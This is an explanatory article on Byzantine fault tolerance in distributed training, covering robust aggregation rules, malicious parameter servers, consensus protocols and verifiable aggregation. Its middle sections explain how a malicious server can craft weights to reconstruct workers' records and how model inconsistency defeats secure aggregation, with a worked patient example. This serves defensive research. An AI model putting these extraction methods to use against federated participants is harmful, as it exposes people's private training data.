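# Tolerating Byzantine Parameter Servers as Well as Byzantine Workers

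## Distributed training with a server, workers and faulty machines

In distributed machine learning, many machines train a single model at once. Usually one machine, the parameter server (or server), holds the model, while other machines, the workers, do the heavy computation on their own shares of the data and send it their results. Any of these machines can break down, and an attacker may take over some of them. Byzantine-resilient learning is the study of training methods that still work when an unknown minority of the machines sends wrong or malicious messages. Most of these methods protect against faulty workers but assume the server is reliable. Since 2019, a smaller body of research has tried to remove that assumption, using replicated servers and workers that check the models they receive. It builds on the training procedure, fault model and robust statistics of the older work.

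### One training step

A model is a vector θ of d numbers, its parameters. A loss function L(θ) measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training data, and training is the search for a θ with low loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids that cost: at each step t it draws a random mini-batch ξₜ of b examples, computes an estimate g of the gradient from those examples alone, and updates the model by

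θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · g(θₜ, ξₜ)

where the learning rate ηₜ is a positive number that sets the length of the step. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Its standard deviation falls with the square root of b, so four times as many examples halve the noise.

Each example contributes to the estimate separately, so n workers can split the batch and take b/n examples each. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting step as two communication rounds. In the first, the server broadcasts θₜ to all workers, and each worker estimates the gradient at θₜ on its own examples. In the second, the workers send their estimates back, and the server averages them and applies the update formula. Each message is as long as the model, so the network tends to be the bottleneck. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters,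 the server sends each worker about 90 megabytes at every step and receives as much back. Federated learning, where the machines are phones or hospital computers that keep their data, has much the same structure, with workers called "clients".

### Byzantine faults

Distributed-systems engineers classify faults by how a machine misbehaves. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists crashes, omissions (the machine leaves some messages unanswered), timing faults (it answers too early or too late) and Byzantine faults, which include all the others because the machine's behaviour is arbitrary. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on the "Byzantine generals problem". A Byzantine machine may have buggy software, a defective chip or mislabelled data, or an attacker may control it.

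A guarantee has to hold in the worst of these cases, so theorists usually imagine a single adversary controlling all the Byzantine machines. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the adversary sees the full training data and every message on the network. It can send anything from the machines it controls, or keep them silent, but it cannot alter messages from correct machines, which are those that follow the protocol. Recipients can verify the sender of each message, so one machine cannot pose as several. The total number of machines of one kind is n, and the largest number of them that may be Byzantine is f, with a subscript w for workers or ps for parameter servers where both appear. The designer fixes f in advance, but nobody knows which machines are Byzantine.

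Averaging cannot survive even f = 1. Take a model with one parameter and three workers whose correct gradient estimates are 2, 3 and 4, with average 3. If the third worker is Byzantine and sends −20, the average becomes −5 and the server moves the parameter the wrong way. There is nothing special about −20. A worker that knows the other two values can produce any average U it wants by sending 3U − 5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement: whatever non-zero weights the server gives its inputs, one Byzantine worker can force the weighted sum to equal any vector at all. (Their server, as in nearly all the work that followed, is reliable by assumption.)

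### Four robust rules

The remedy is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which combines several vectors so that a minority of arbitrary ones has limited effect on the result. The median does this for single numbers. For example, the median of 2, 3 and −20 is 2. As long as most inputs are correct, the others cannot push the median outside the range of the correct values. Vectors have no equally obvious middle, and the common rules handle this differently.

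Two of the rules work on one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the inputs' values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked out how fast training converges with each rule in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved the median's resilience for non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have, in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Both rules need a correct majority, n ≥ 2f + 1, and the trimmed mean must also discard at least f values from each end.

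Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole vectors. It scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m best vectors, which wastes less of the correct workers' computation. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) give the requirement n ≥ 2f + 3 for these rules in *Garfield*, a software library for Byzantine-resilient training.

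Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) finds the subset of n − f input vectors with the smallest diameter, meaning the largest distance between any two members, and returns that subset's average. It needs n ≥ 2f + 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trace the function to 1985 work in robust statistics. Blanchard and colleagues rejected the same idea because of the computation it requires, since the number of subsets grows quickly. There are 5 subsets when one of five workers may be Byzantine, but 125,970 when eight of twenty may be.

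Suppose that four correct workers send the two-dimensional gradients (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 3), whose average is (2, 2.5), and that a fifth, Byzantine worker sends (−18, 10). The first coordinates in order are −18, 1, 2, 2, 3, with median 2, and the second coordinates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, with median 3. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (2, 3), a vector that no worker sent. MDA compares the five subsets of four vectors. The subset of correct vectors has diameter 3, the distance from (2, 1) to (2, 4), while every subset that includes the corrupt vector has a diameter of about 22. MDA therefore drops the corrupt vector and returns (2, 2.5), the average of the correct gradients.

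A cleverer attacker sends a plausible vector, such as (1, 1). The subset without (2, 4) then has diameter 2.83, which is less than 3, so MDA keeps the Byzantine vector and discards a correct one.

| Fifth vector | Average | Coordinate-wise median | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−18, 10) | (−2, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 2.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1.8, 2.2) | (2, 2) | (1.75, 1.75) |

When the Byzantine worker sends the plausible vector, the plain average comes closest to (2, 2.5). Robust rules limit the worst-case error but are somewhat less accurate when the inputs are mild. None of them reliably identifies the Byzantine worker.

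### Why the noise must be small

The damage a plausible Byzantine vector can do depends on how widely the correct vectors are spread. MDA's subset contains at least one correct vector, and its diameter is at most that of the correct vectors. So a Byzantine vector in the subset lies within one diameter of a correct vector, and within two diameters of the correct vector it replaced. Byzantine vectors can replace at most f of the n − f correct vectors, so they can shift the average by at most 2f/(n − f) times the diameter of the correct vectors.

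That shift is harmless if the true gradient is long in comparison, and fatal if it is short. Hence the condition that El-Mhamdi and colleagues impose, for every correct worker at every step:

c · (2f / (n − f)) · σ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖, for some constant c > 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the worker's gradient estimate, taken over the whole vector, and ‖∇L(θ)‖ is the length of the true gradient. The other rules use the same inequality with a different factor in place of 2f/(n − f). The inequality is meant to ensure what Blanchard and colleagues named (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. This property mainly requires the rule's expected output to have an inner product of at least (1 − sin α)‖∇L(θ)‖² with the true gradient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, so that steps go downhill on average whatever the Byzantine workers send.

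The factors differ a great deal. With the formulas that Guerraoui and colleagues list for the median and Krum, and the one above for MDA, 18 workers of which 5 may be Byzantine give these limits on σ as a multiple of the gradient's length:

| Rule | Factor | Limit on σ / ‖∇L(θ)‖ for n = 18, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | √(2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))) | 0.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | √(n − f) | 0.28 |
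| MDA | 2f / (n − f) | 1.3 |

Guerraoui and colleagues give MDA a stricter factor, 2√2·f/(n − f), which lowers its limit to 0.92, still more than three times the median's limit.

When the condition fails, the correct workers' gradients can differ so much that a minority sending similar values controls the result. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and three correct workers, on very noisy data, send 9, 0 and −6, which average 1. Two Byzantine workers both send −5. The three closest values are then −6, −5 and −5, so MDA returns about −5.3, and the median of all five is −5. Both results have the wrong sign, so the server updates the model in the direction that increases the loss. If the correct workers had sent 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the same two Byzantine values would have had little effect, because MDA would have returned 1 and the median would have been 0.8.

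Training eventually violates this condition, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Larger batches help. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the noise over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier and compared it with what the rules require. With one Byzantine worker, batches of 32 were enough for MDA, but with five, even batches of 256 were too small. No batch size they tried met Multi-Krum's requirement. They also ran a 2019 attack, *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts each coordinate slightly, within the natural spread. With 8 of 20 workers Byzantine, it cut accuracy from 67% to about 40%, although the number of Byzantine workers was within MDA's limit. However, *Differential Privacy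 and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that violates it may still succeed.

Recent research studies how much error a rule must leave, not only whether it is resilient. The usual measure, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), is a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the correct vectors may be at most κ times the correct vectors' mean squared distance from that average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no rule gets κ below f/(n − 2f). They also prove that Multi-Krum, in the version that takes the m lowest-scoring vectors at once, is robust whenever n > 2f, which the 2017 paper had left open. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use κ to do without the noise condition, but they accept a final error that does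 not shrink to zero, due partly to gradient noise and partly to differences between the workers' data. Momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, removes the part due to noise. They prove that neither plain robust SGD nor its momentum version can avoid the part due to data. Momentum also counters attacks like the one above, whose small shifts otherwise accumulate from round to round, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains. Researchers have since applied it to newer training algorithms, including Muon in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026). Differing data remain the hard case, because an honest worker with unusual data looks much like a corrupt one. To address this, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, have the server learn a weight for each client along with the model.

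### Slow networks and training in lockstep

In this literature, "asynchronous" can describe either a network or a training algorithm. An asynchronous network has no upper bound on message delay, so a machine waiting for a reply can't tell whether the sender is faulty or the reply is just late. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as it arrives, even if the worker computed it on a model several steps old. Kardam, a 2018 system, defends this kind of training against Byzantine workers.

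The protocols that tolerate Byzantine servers train synchronously over an asynchronous network. In ByzSGD, the protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the update at step t uses only gradients from step t, so a gradient that arrives too late is not used. Because f workers may never respond, a server cannot wait for all n. It waits for a quorum of q ≤ n − f messages and then aggregates them.

This raises the number of machines needed. The f missing messages may all be from slow but correct workers, in which case the quorum still contains f Byzantine vectors, so the rule's requirement applies to q rather than n. Guerraoui and colleagues put the increase at f machines. To take a median with f = 1, a server needs three vectors, which requires three workers on a network with bounded delays and four on an asynchronous one. In general, q ≥ 2f + 1 and q ≤ n − f together give n ≥ 3f + 1, so protocols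 for asynchronous networks tolerate fewer than a third of their machines being Byzantine, while bounded delays would allow almost half.

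## What a Byzantine server can do

A quorum and a robust rule limit the harm that Byzantine workers can do, provided the server waits for the quorum and applies the rule. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) observe in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that the median, Krum and the other common defences all depend on this. A Byzantine server may depart from the protocol in any way and at any step, so the models it sends out may have no relation to the gradients it received.

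### Crashed, curious and Byzantine servers

A crashed server stops sending messages but never sends a false one. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) points out that when a single machine holds the model, its crash can halt the training run. The operator can restart from the last saved model, so the damage is mostly lost time.

An honest-but-curious server, as *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* defines it, computes every aggregate correctly but also analyses the gradients to learn about the workers' data. This harms the workers' privacy but does not corrupt the model. The word "malicious" does not reliably distinguish a Byzantine server from an honest-but-curious one. In *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2020) defend against a "malicious" server, but they assume that regulation or fear for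 its reputation keeps it from deviating from the protocol. By the definitions above, that server is honest-but-curious, and their defence is not meant to stop it from sending a false model.

A Byzantine worker's vector has to pass through aggregation, which can limit its effect. In the earlier example of five workers, the correct gradients had diameter 3, so the Byzantine worker could not have moved MDA's result by more than 2f/(n − f) · 3 = 1.5. An attacker who controls the only server has no such limit. The attacker can send out any model θ′, which has the same effect as an SGD step with the "gradient" (θₜ − θ′)/ηₜ. A better aggregation rule doesn't help, because θ′ never goes through it. This is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that such a machine "can write whatever it wants to the final model", and it holds even if every worker is correct.

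The attacker can also interfere with the aggregation. Lesaignoux and colleagues list false similarity scores, false thresholds and false decisions about which updates to keep. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adds collusion, where the server favours the updates of Byzantine workers and gives them as much weight as the attacker wants.

### False models, loud and quiet

The crudest attack is to send everyone a useless model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues test a server that multiplies the correct model by a negative number and another that replaces the weights with random numbers. A worker can usually detect either attack by measuring the model's loss on its own data before training, but if there is only one server, the worker has nowhere else to get the correct model. The attacker could also train a model that works on ordinary inputs but fails on a few chosen ones, and checking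 the average loss would not reveal the fault.

Equivocation means sending different models to different workers in the same step, where the protocol requires the same one. *Fed-MS*, a 2024 design by Qi, Ma and colleagues for networks of outdoor edge servers, treats this as the worst case. Its workers cannot talk to each other directly, so they cannot detect it. A lone server already has complete control over the final model, so it gains little by equivocating. Equivocation matters more when there are several servers. Suppose that a model has one parameter, that two correct servers hold the values 1 and 3, and that each worker takes the median of three servers' values. A Byzantine third server sends 0 to worker A and 4 to worker B. The medians are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the attacker has helped keep the models the two workers train on as far apart as those of the correct servers. Neither false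 value looks implausible to the worker that receives it.

A small shift at every step is harder still to spot. El-Mhamdi and colleagues include a server that multiplies each weight by 1.035. Twenty such multiplications would double the weights if training did nothing to pull them back. Training does pull back, but not all the way. Let the server add a fixed vector δ to the model after each correct update:

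θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + δ

The model can settle only where η∇L(θ) = δ, so the gradient there has length ‖δ‖/η instead of zero. For the loss ½(θ − 5)², with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, training settles at 5.2 instead of 5. Lowering the learning rate increases the error, because it shrinks the correct steps but not the shift δ. At η = 0.01, training settles at 7. A worker has only the old model, the new model and its own gradient, so it cannot easily distinguish δ from the effect of other workers' gradients.

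Selective omission means leaving some workers' gradients out of the aggregate, which requires no false numbers. The best evidence of what this can do comes from a study of attackers on the network, *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022). The attacker first watches several rounds and records how much the loss on one target class falls when each client takes part. It then blocks the clients that seem to help that class most. In a text-classification task, blocking 5 clients cut accuracy on the target class from 87% to 17%, and adding an equal number of poisoning clients cut it to 0%. A server could choose its victims more precisely because it receives each update separately, whereas an attacker watching encrypted traffic has to infer each client's contribution from the combined model.

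Severi and colleagues note that blocking too many clients would hurt the whole model and give the attack away. Blocking only a few is hard to detect, because on an asynchronous network even a correct server proceeds without up to f of the gradients. A server that always omits the same f workers may just have slow connections to them. Losing a few workers mainly adds noise if all workers draw their data from the same distribution, as ByzSGD's proof assumes, but it matters a great deal if an omitted worker holds most of the examples of some class.

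Finally, the server can send nothing. Workers can tell a silent server from a slow one only if message delays have a known bound. If the only server goes silent, training stops, which is easy to notice even if the cause is unclear. Ignoring only a few workers is less conspicuous and has the same effect as omitting their gradients, since they can't compute gradients without the model.

### Models crafted to extract data

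A Byzantine server can also use the model to read the workers' data. The simplest version of this attack uses one neuron in the model's first layer. For a record x, the neuron computes w · x + b, where w is its weights and b its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the result is positive, the gradient with respect to b is some number s and the gradient with respect to w is s · x, so the server can divide the second by the first to get x. For example, if the record describes a patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 140, and s = 0.2, the worker would send (12.6, 28) and 0.2, and the server would recover (63, 140).

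A batch of many patients normally hides this, because the division then yields a weighted mixture of all the records that activated the neuron. A server that chooses the weights can undo the mixing. It sets w to respond only to age and b to −60, so that only patients over 60 activate the neuron. It gives a second neuron the same weights but sets b to −65. If both neurons feed into the next layer in the same way, subtracting one's gradients from the other's leaves the contribution of patients over 60 but not over 65. If exactly one patient is in that range, the same division returns that patient's complete record, not just the age.

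Earlier attacks of this kind provided no way to tell whether such a slice held one record or several. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an algebraic test that certifies when a slice holds only one record, and recovers exact records from tabular data even in large batches. The attack assumes that workers take a single gradient step and load the model they receive without checking it.

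Researchers disagree about how serious these attacks are in practice. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews the known attacks and argues that none is both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. Image models usually begin with convolutional layers, so the attacker must either insert a new first layer, which common software rejects or ignores, or set the existing filters to pass the image through unchanged, which a worker can detect by inspecting them. SEER, a subtler attack, finds its malicious weights by optimisation, but it depends on batch normalisation, which federated systems often avoid, and it weakens when workers take several local steps.

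This reassurance only partly applies to medical records. A network for tabular data often already has a fully connected first layer, so the attacker doesn't need to insert one. Still, a row of neurons with identical weights and stepped biases looks odd to anyone who examines it, so the danger is greatest for workers that don't inspect the model.

Equivocation makes extraction possible even when cryptography hides the individual gradients. Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals only the sum of the workers' updates to the server. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the real model to one target and sends everyone else a model whose gradient is zero whatever their data. The sum then equals the target's gradient. The attack works for any number of workers and even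 against a perfect secure-aggregation protocol, because the protocol still adds up its inputs correctly. It requires that workers not compare models, and *Flamingo* (2023) describes a low-overhead way to make the sum unreadable when their models differ.

### A correct model is not a private one

Replicating the server helps with only part of this. If each worker trains on the median of several servers' models, and most of those servers are correct and have similar models, a Byzantine minority cannot install crafted weights. But ByzSGD's workers send their gradients to every server, so with five servers they have to trust five machines, instead of one, not to analyse those gradients. If batches are small enough, a curious server can recover training data without crafted weights. Diana and colleagues cite passive attacks that recover batches of up to 200 records, as long as the batch is smaller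 than the number of input features.

The usual privacy tools are hard to combine with robust aggregation. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a robust rule has to compare, as Wang and colleagues describe. In differential privacy, workers add random noise to their gradients, which spreads out the correct gradients and makes Byzantine vectors harder to distinguish from them. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* finds that, with this noise, its resilience guarantee holds only for a Byzantine fraction of order b/(√d + b), where b is the batch size and d the number of parameters. For ResNet-50 and batches of 256, that expression is about 5%, before an unspecified constant factor. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) reports that a client can send manipulated gradients to reconstruct other clients' data, and that standard robustness defences may increase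 this leakage.

### The adversary in GuanYu and ByzSGD

GuanYu and ByzSGD, the two protocols of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, do not address privacy. They assume the all-seeing adversary described earlier, which already has the training data, so a proof that training succeeds against it does not show that the data stays secret. The adversary controls only its own machines and cannot forge identities. If it could forge them, one Byzantine server could pose as twenty, and a limit on f would not constrain the adversary.

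Byzantine servers and workers can also coordinate their attacks. This setting is more demanding than that of Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, where workers check an untrusted server's result but never upload false information to help it. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that no pattern of broken connections between correct servers lasts forever, because a permanently disconnected server could not keep its model close to the others.

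### What counts as success

The adversary aims to stop training from reaching a state it could have reached without interference. In ByzSGD's proof, the adversary fails if the drift between correct servers and ‖∇L(θ)‖ at each correct server's model both tend to zero as the number of steps grows. In a finite run, the most one can expect is that correct servers hold nearly the same model, near a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

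Neither part is enough alone. Servers that all ignore the gradients and keep their initial model have no drift, but they don't learn anything. Correct servers can also reach zero gradient while holding different models. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and one correct server could settle at each. Averaging their models gives θ = 0, where the loss is 1, the highest value between the minima.

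The gradient is also zero at θ = 0, which shows that the criterion is modest. A stationary point need not be a minimum, and even a minimum may not give good predictions for every group in the data. Ordinary SGD on a neural network has no stronger general guarantee, so meeting the criterion means that Byzantine machines have not weakened that guarantee. The criterion does not apply to the models that Byzantine servers hold.

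### A hospital consortium

Suppose seven hospitals train a diagnostic model together and hospital A hosts the only server. An attacker who takes over that server can send the other six hospitals any model, even if all six follow the protocol perfectly. The attack that is hardest to notice might be leaving out one hospital's gradients. If hospital C treats most of the patients with some rare disease, leaving out its gradients would make the model poor at recognising that disease but barely change its overall accuracy.

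The consortium could instead place servers at several hospitals. Each server should be at a different site, because a break-in at A that captures three replicas in one machine room uses up three of the failures that f allows. If A's server and A's worker both fail, that counts as one server failure and one worker failure.

Training may then succeed by the two-part criterion while the patients still get a false model. Nobody knows which servers are correct, so if the diagnostic software downloads its final model from a single replica, that replica may be Byzantine and the attacker can choose the model. The software therefore has to take the coordinate-wise median of several copies, as the workers do. As with gradients, 2f + 1 copies are enough, and on an asynchronous network the software should ask 3f + 1 servers and use the first 2f + 1 replies.

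A hospital cannot rely on finding matching copies of the model, because correct servers agree only approximately. Two hospitals that receive copies from different servers may therefore install slightly different models. The difference is probably harmless for the diagnoses, but awkward if a regulator has approved one particular file. Installing identical files would require exact agreement on a single version.

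## Restoring a trusted server by consensus or by proof

The hospital consortium would get identical model files if its servers agreed exactly on every update, and the correct servers would together act like one honest server. Alternatively, the consortium could keep hospital A's single server and require evidence that it had combined the gradients correctly, so the workers could catch the server if it deviated. Both approaches keep the single-server training algorithm and its existing convergence proofs.

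### One training step with replicated servers

State machine replication keeps several copies of a program identical by feeding them the same inputs. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) states that all correct copies must receive every command and process the commands in the same order. The program must also be deterministic, so that the same state and command always lead to the same new state. In distributed training, the state is the model θₜ and the command at step t is the set of gradients to aggregate. Step numbers already put the commands in order, and rules such as the median give the same result whatever order the gradients come in, so the servers only have to agree on which gradients to include at each step.

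Suppose there are four servers and seven workers, and up to one server and two workers may be Byzantine. All correct servers hold the same θₜ. Each worker computes a gradient, signs it and sends it to all four servers. One server acts as leader. It waits for five gradients, then proposes a list with the name of each worker that sent one and the hash of its gradient. A hash is a short fingerprint (32 bytes with SHA-256), and finding two different gradients with the same hash is practically impossible. A server that lacks a gradient on the list fetches it from another server and checks it against the hash.

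The servers then vote on the list in two rounds, as in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol Castro and Liskov published in 1999. A round ends for a server when three of the four servers, including itself, have voted for the same list. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, at least one of which is correct, and a correct server never votes for two lists from the same leader. Two correct servers therefore cannot choose different lists. The second round protects the decision if the leader fails halfway, because by then enough servers have recorded it that the next leader has to keep it. In general, tolerating f faulty servers takes 3f + 1 servers and 2f + 1 matching votes in each round.

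Each server now applies the same robust rule to the same five gradients and makes the same update. A worker can trust the new model as soon as two servers agree on it, since at least one of them is correct. To avoid downloading two full copies, the worker can download the model from one server, compute its hash, and compare that with the hashes from the others.

The result is exactly what an honest server would have computed from those five gradients. If a Byzantine worker sends different gradients to different servers, the list still contains only one of them. But a Byzantine leader can choose which five gradients go on the list and leave out hospital C every time, so the servers should take turns as leader. As in ByzSGD, every server also reads every gradient.

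Keeping the copies identical is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive, so two correct servers could compute slightly different models, and their hashes would not match. The servers have to fix the order of additions or use integers, and any random choices must come from a shared seed.

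### Blockchains as coordinators

A blockchain is a replicated log in which each entry, or block, contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old block without changing all the later ones. Bouhata and colleagues treat blockchain as one of three main approaches to Byzantine faults in distributed learning. The other two are filtering, which includes the robust rules, and coding, where workers compute overlapping gradients so errors show up as mismatches.

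*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes FL-PBFT, a version of PBFT for companies that need fast and final decisions. It keeps PBFT's three phases (the proposal and two rounds of voting), but the leader must also show that the proposed model updates come from real federated training, and the other replicas assess the updates before they vote. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) likewise aims to turn the consensus process into an active defence.

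With such checks, replicas vote both on what the workers sent and on whether an update is good. Correct replicas can always settle the first question, which is a matter of fact, but their answer to the second depends on the data they test the update on. An update from hospital C, which has unusual patients, may look harmful on every other hospital's data, and a majority could then vote to exclude it, while a backdoored update may look fine to every replica.

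The number of messages limits how many machines can vote. When nothing goes wrong, PBFT with n replicas sends n − 1 proposals, (n − 1)² messages in the first vote and n(n − 1) in the second. The total is 2n(n − 1), or 24 messages for 4 replicas, 180 for 10 and 19,800 for 100, which is a good reason to let a small committee vote instead of every client. Storage is also a problem if the chain holds the gradients. For ResNet-50, whose gradients take 90 megabytes each, 1,000 steps with five gradients per step would add 450 gigabytes to every copy of the chain, while storing only the hashes would add 160 kilobytes. However, a gradient can't be rebuilt from its hash, so some machines must still keep the gradients for as long as anyone may need to check them.

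### Is agreement too expensive?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues considered state machine replication for ByzSGD and rejected it. They argue that it is impractical because replicas would have to exchange, and often retransmit, gradients and models of up to several hundred megabytes to agree on the order of updates, when the network is already the bottleneck. They add that replicas don't need to be identical, since learning is "easier than consensus". Also, in networks with no bound on message delay, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the servers ever reach a decision.

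The argument about communication overhead is right if replicas vote on whole vectors, but they can vote on hashes instead. In the example with four servers, agreement takes 24 messages. Even at a kilobyte each, these total less than a three-thousandth of the size of one ResNet-50 gradient. Workers must still send their gradients to all four servers, which quadruples their uploads, but ByzSGD also requires workers to send to every server. Consensus may even reduce downloads, because a worker needs one full model and a few hashes, whereas a ByzSGD worker on an asynchronous network downloads several full models and takes their median.

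The remaining overhead is mostly delay. Each step needs three more message delays, one for the proposal and two for the votes. ByzSGD avoids this because its servers communicate with each other only once every several steps. The extra delay hardly matters in a data centre, where messages take well under a millisecond and a 90-megabyte gradient takes 72 milliseconds on a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Between hospitals with message delays of 50 milliseconds, agreement would add about 150 milliseconds to a step in which sending one gradient at 1 gigabit per second takes 720 milliseconds. A Byzantine worker can add further delay by sending its gradient to only some of the servers, which forces the others to fetch it. A silent leader causes a longer delay because the servers have to wait before they replace it.

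El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure ByzSGD's overhead against ordinary TensorFlow, so their results do not establish how ByzSGD compares with a replicated server that votes on hashes.

### Is agreement impossible?

The theoretical objection comes from a theorem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published in 1985. On an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that all correct machines reach a decision, even if the only possible fault is one machine crashing. The proof first shows that any such protocol has a starting state from which more than one decision is possible. It then lets an adversary control the message delays and hold back any message that would settle the outcome. The other machines must be able to continue without that message, because its sender may have crashed. The adversary can arrange the deliveries so that the outcome stays open forever, even though every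 message eventually arrives.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the protocol finishes, but a protocol can still guarantee that correct machines never disagree. In PBFT, correct replicas never settle on different lists, however slow the network is, and they make progress once delays stay within some bound. An hour of network trouble therefore only stalls training for an hour.

Randomised protocols don't even need that bound. When the votes are split, the machines toss coins to choose what to back next, and the adversary cannot base its message delays on a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Ben-Or published the first such protocol in 1983. In later versions, all machines share the result of each toss, so each round has a fixed chance of ending in agreement. If that chance is one half, the protocol takes two rounds on average, and the probability that it is still running after 20 rounds is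 about one in a million. These protocols also need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

A guarantee that holds with probability one should be good enough for stochastic gradient descent, which is itself random. ByzSGD's proof also relies on chance. It assumes that every possible combination of messages from correct servers arrives with at least some fixed probability ρ, so the adversary cannot choose the delays freely. Bracha and Toueg showed in 1985 that a very similar assumption makes consensus possible even for deterministic machines. The impossibility theorem is therefore a weak reason to prefer ByzSGD, at least under the conditions in which El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove it works.

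### Is agreement unnecessary?

The best-supported claim is that learning is easier than consensus. By the criterion given earlier, training succeeds if the correct servers' models draw together and the gradient tends to zero, and neither requires the models ever to be equal. On an asynchronous network, a deterministic protocol can bring numbers on different machines arbitrarily close together, but by the 1985 theorem no such protocol can guarantee to make them exactly equal. Learning is easier in the precise sense that it has a deterministic solution on such a network, while consensus does not. ByzSGD therefore lets the servers' models differ and periodically pulls them together.

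ByzSGD solves an easier problem than consensus but requires more servers, 3f + 2 rather than 3f + 1. If each of the seven hospitals runs a server, consensus tolerates two Byzantine servers and ByzSGD only one. ByzSGD also needs a new convergence proof, with assumptions about how the models drift apart, whereas the proof for a single server still applies to a replicated state machine. And if a regulator has approved one particular file, the hospitals need exact agreement.

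*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) pursues an intermediate goal by applying strong eventual consistency to robust aggregation. Under this condition, replicas that have received the same updates hold the same state, regardless of the order in which the updates arrived. Replicas may differ while one is still missing a message, but they don't have to vote before moving on.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues thus show that training is possible without consensus, but not that consensus is impractical. For a few servers with good connections, consensus may well be the simpler choice.

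### Proving that a sum is correct

The other approach lets one server do the aggregation and checks the result. A worker could check it by repeating the aggregation, but it would have to download, and so could see, every other worker's gradient. Verifiable aggregation is meant to make checking take much less work and keep the individual updates private.

Liao and colleagues do this for a plain sum with EIFL. It builds on secure aggregation, in which clients add random masks to their updates and the masks cancel or are removable once the server has added everything up. One run has six rounds:

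1. The clients exchange public keys through the server.
2. Each client splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and sends one, encrypted, to each other client. Any t clients can then remove the masks of a client that drops out.
3. Each client masks its update, signs it and uploads it. The server adds up the masked updates and sends the masked sum to everyone.
4. Each client computes the hash of the masked sum and uses it as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which produces a vector V as long as the model. The client computes the inner product of V with its own update, which is a single number, masks and signs it, and uploads it. The server forwards these numbers to all clients.
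5. The clients send each other, in encrypted form, what they need to remove the masks.
6. Each client removes the masks to get the sum of the updates. It accepts the sum if the inner product of V with the sum equals the sum of the clients' inner products.

Suppose three clients have the unmasked updates (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), which add up to (6, 7). If V is (5, 3), the clients' inner products are 11, 18 and 22, which add up to 51, the same as V · (6, 7). A server that knew V in advance could cheat by returning (9, 2), since V · (9, 2) is also 51. Some earlier schemes, such as VERSA, therefore rely on the clients to keep V secret from the server.

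EIFL needs no such secret because V depends on what the server returns. If the server returns (9, 2), the hash changes and V becomes, for example, (2, 9). The clients now report 20, 15 and 40, which add up to 75, but V · (9, 2) is 36, so they reject the result. Equivocation, where the server sends different sums to different clients, also fails because the clients derive different vectors V and their inner products are inconsistent.

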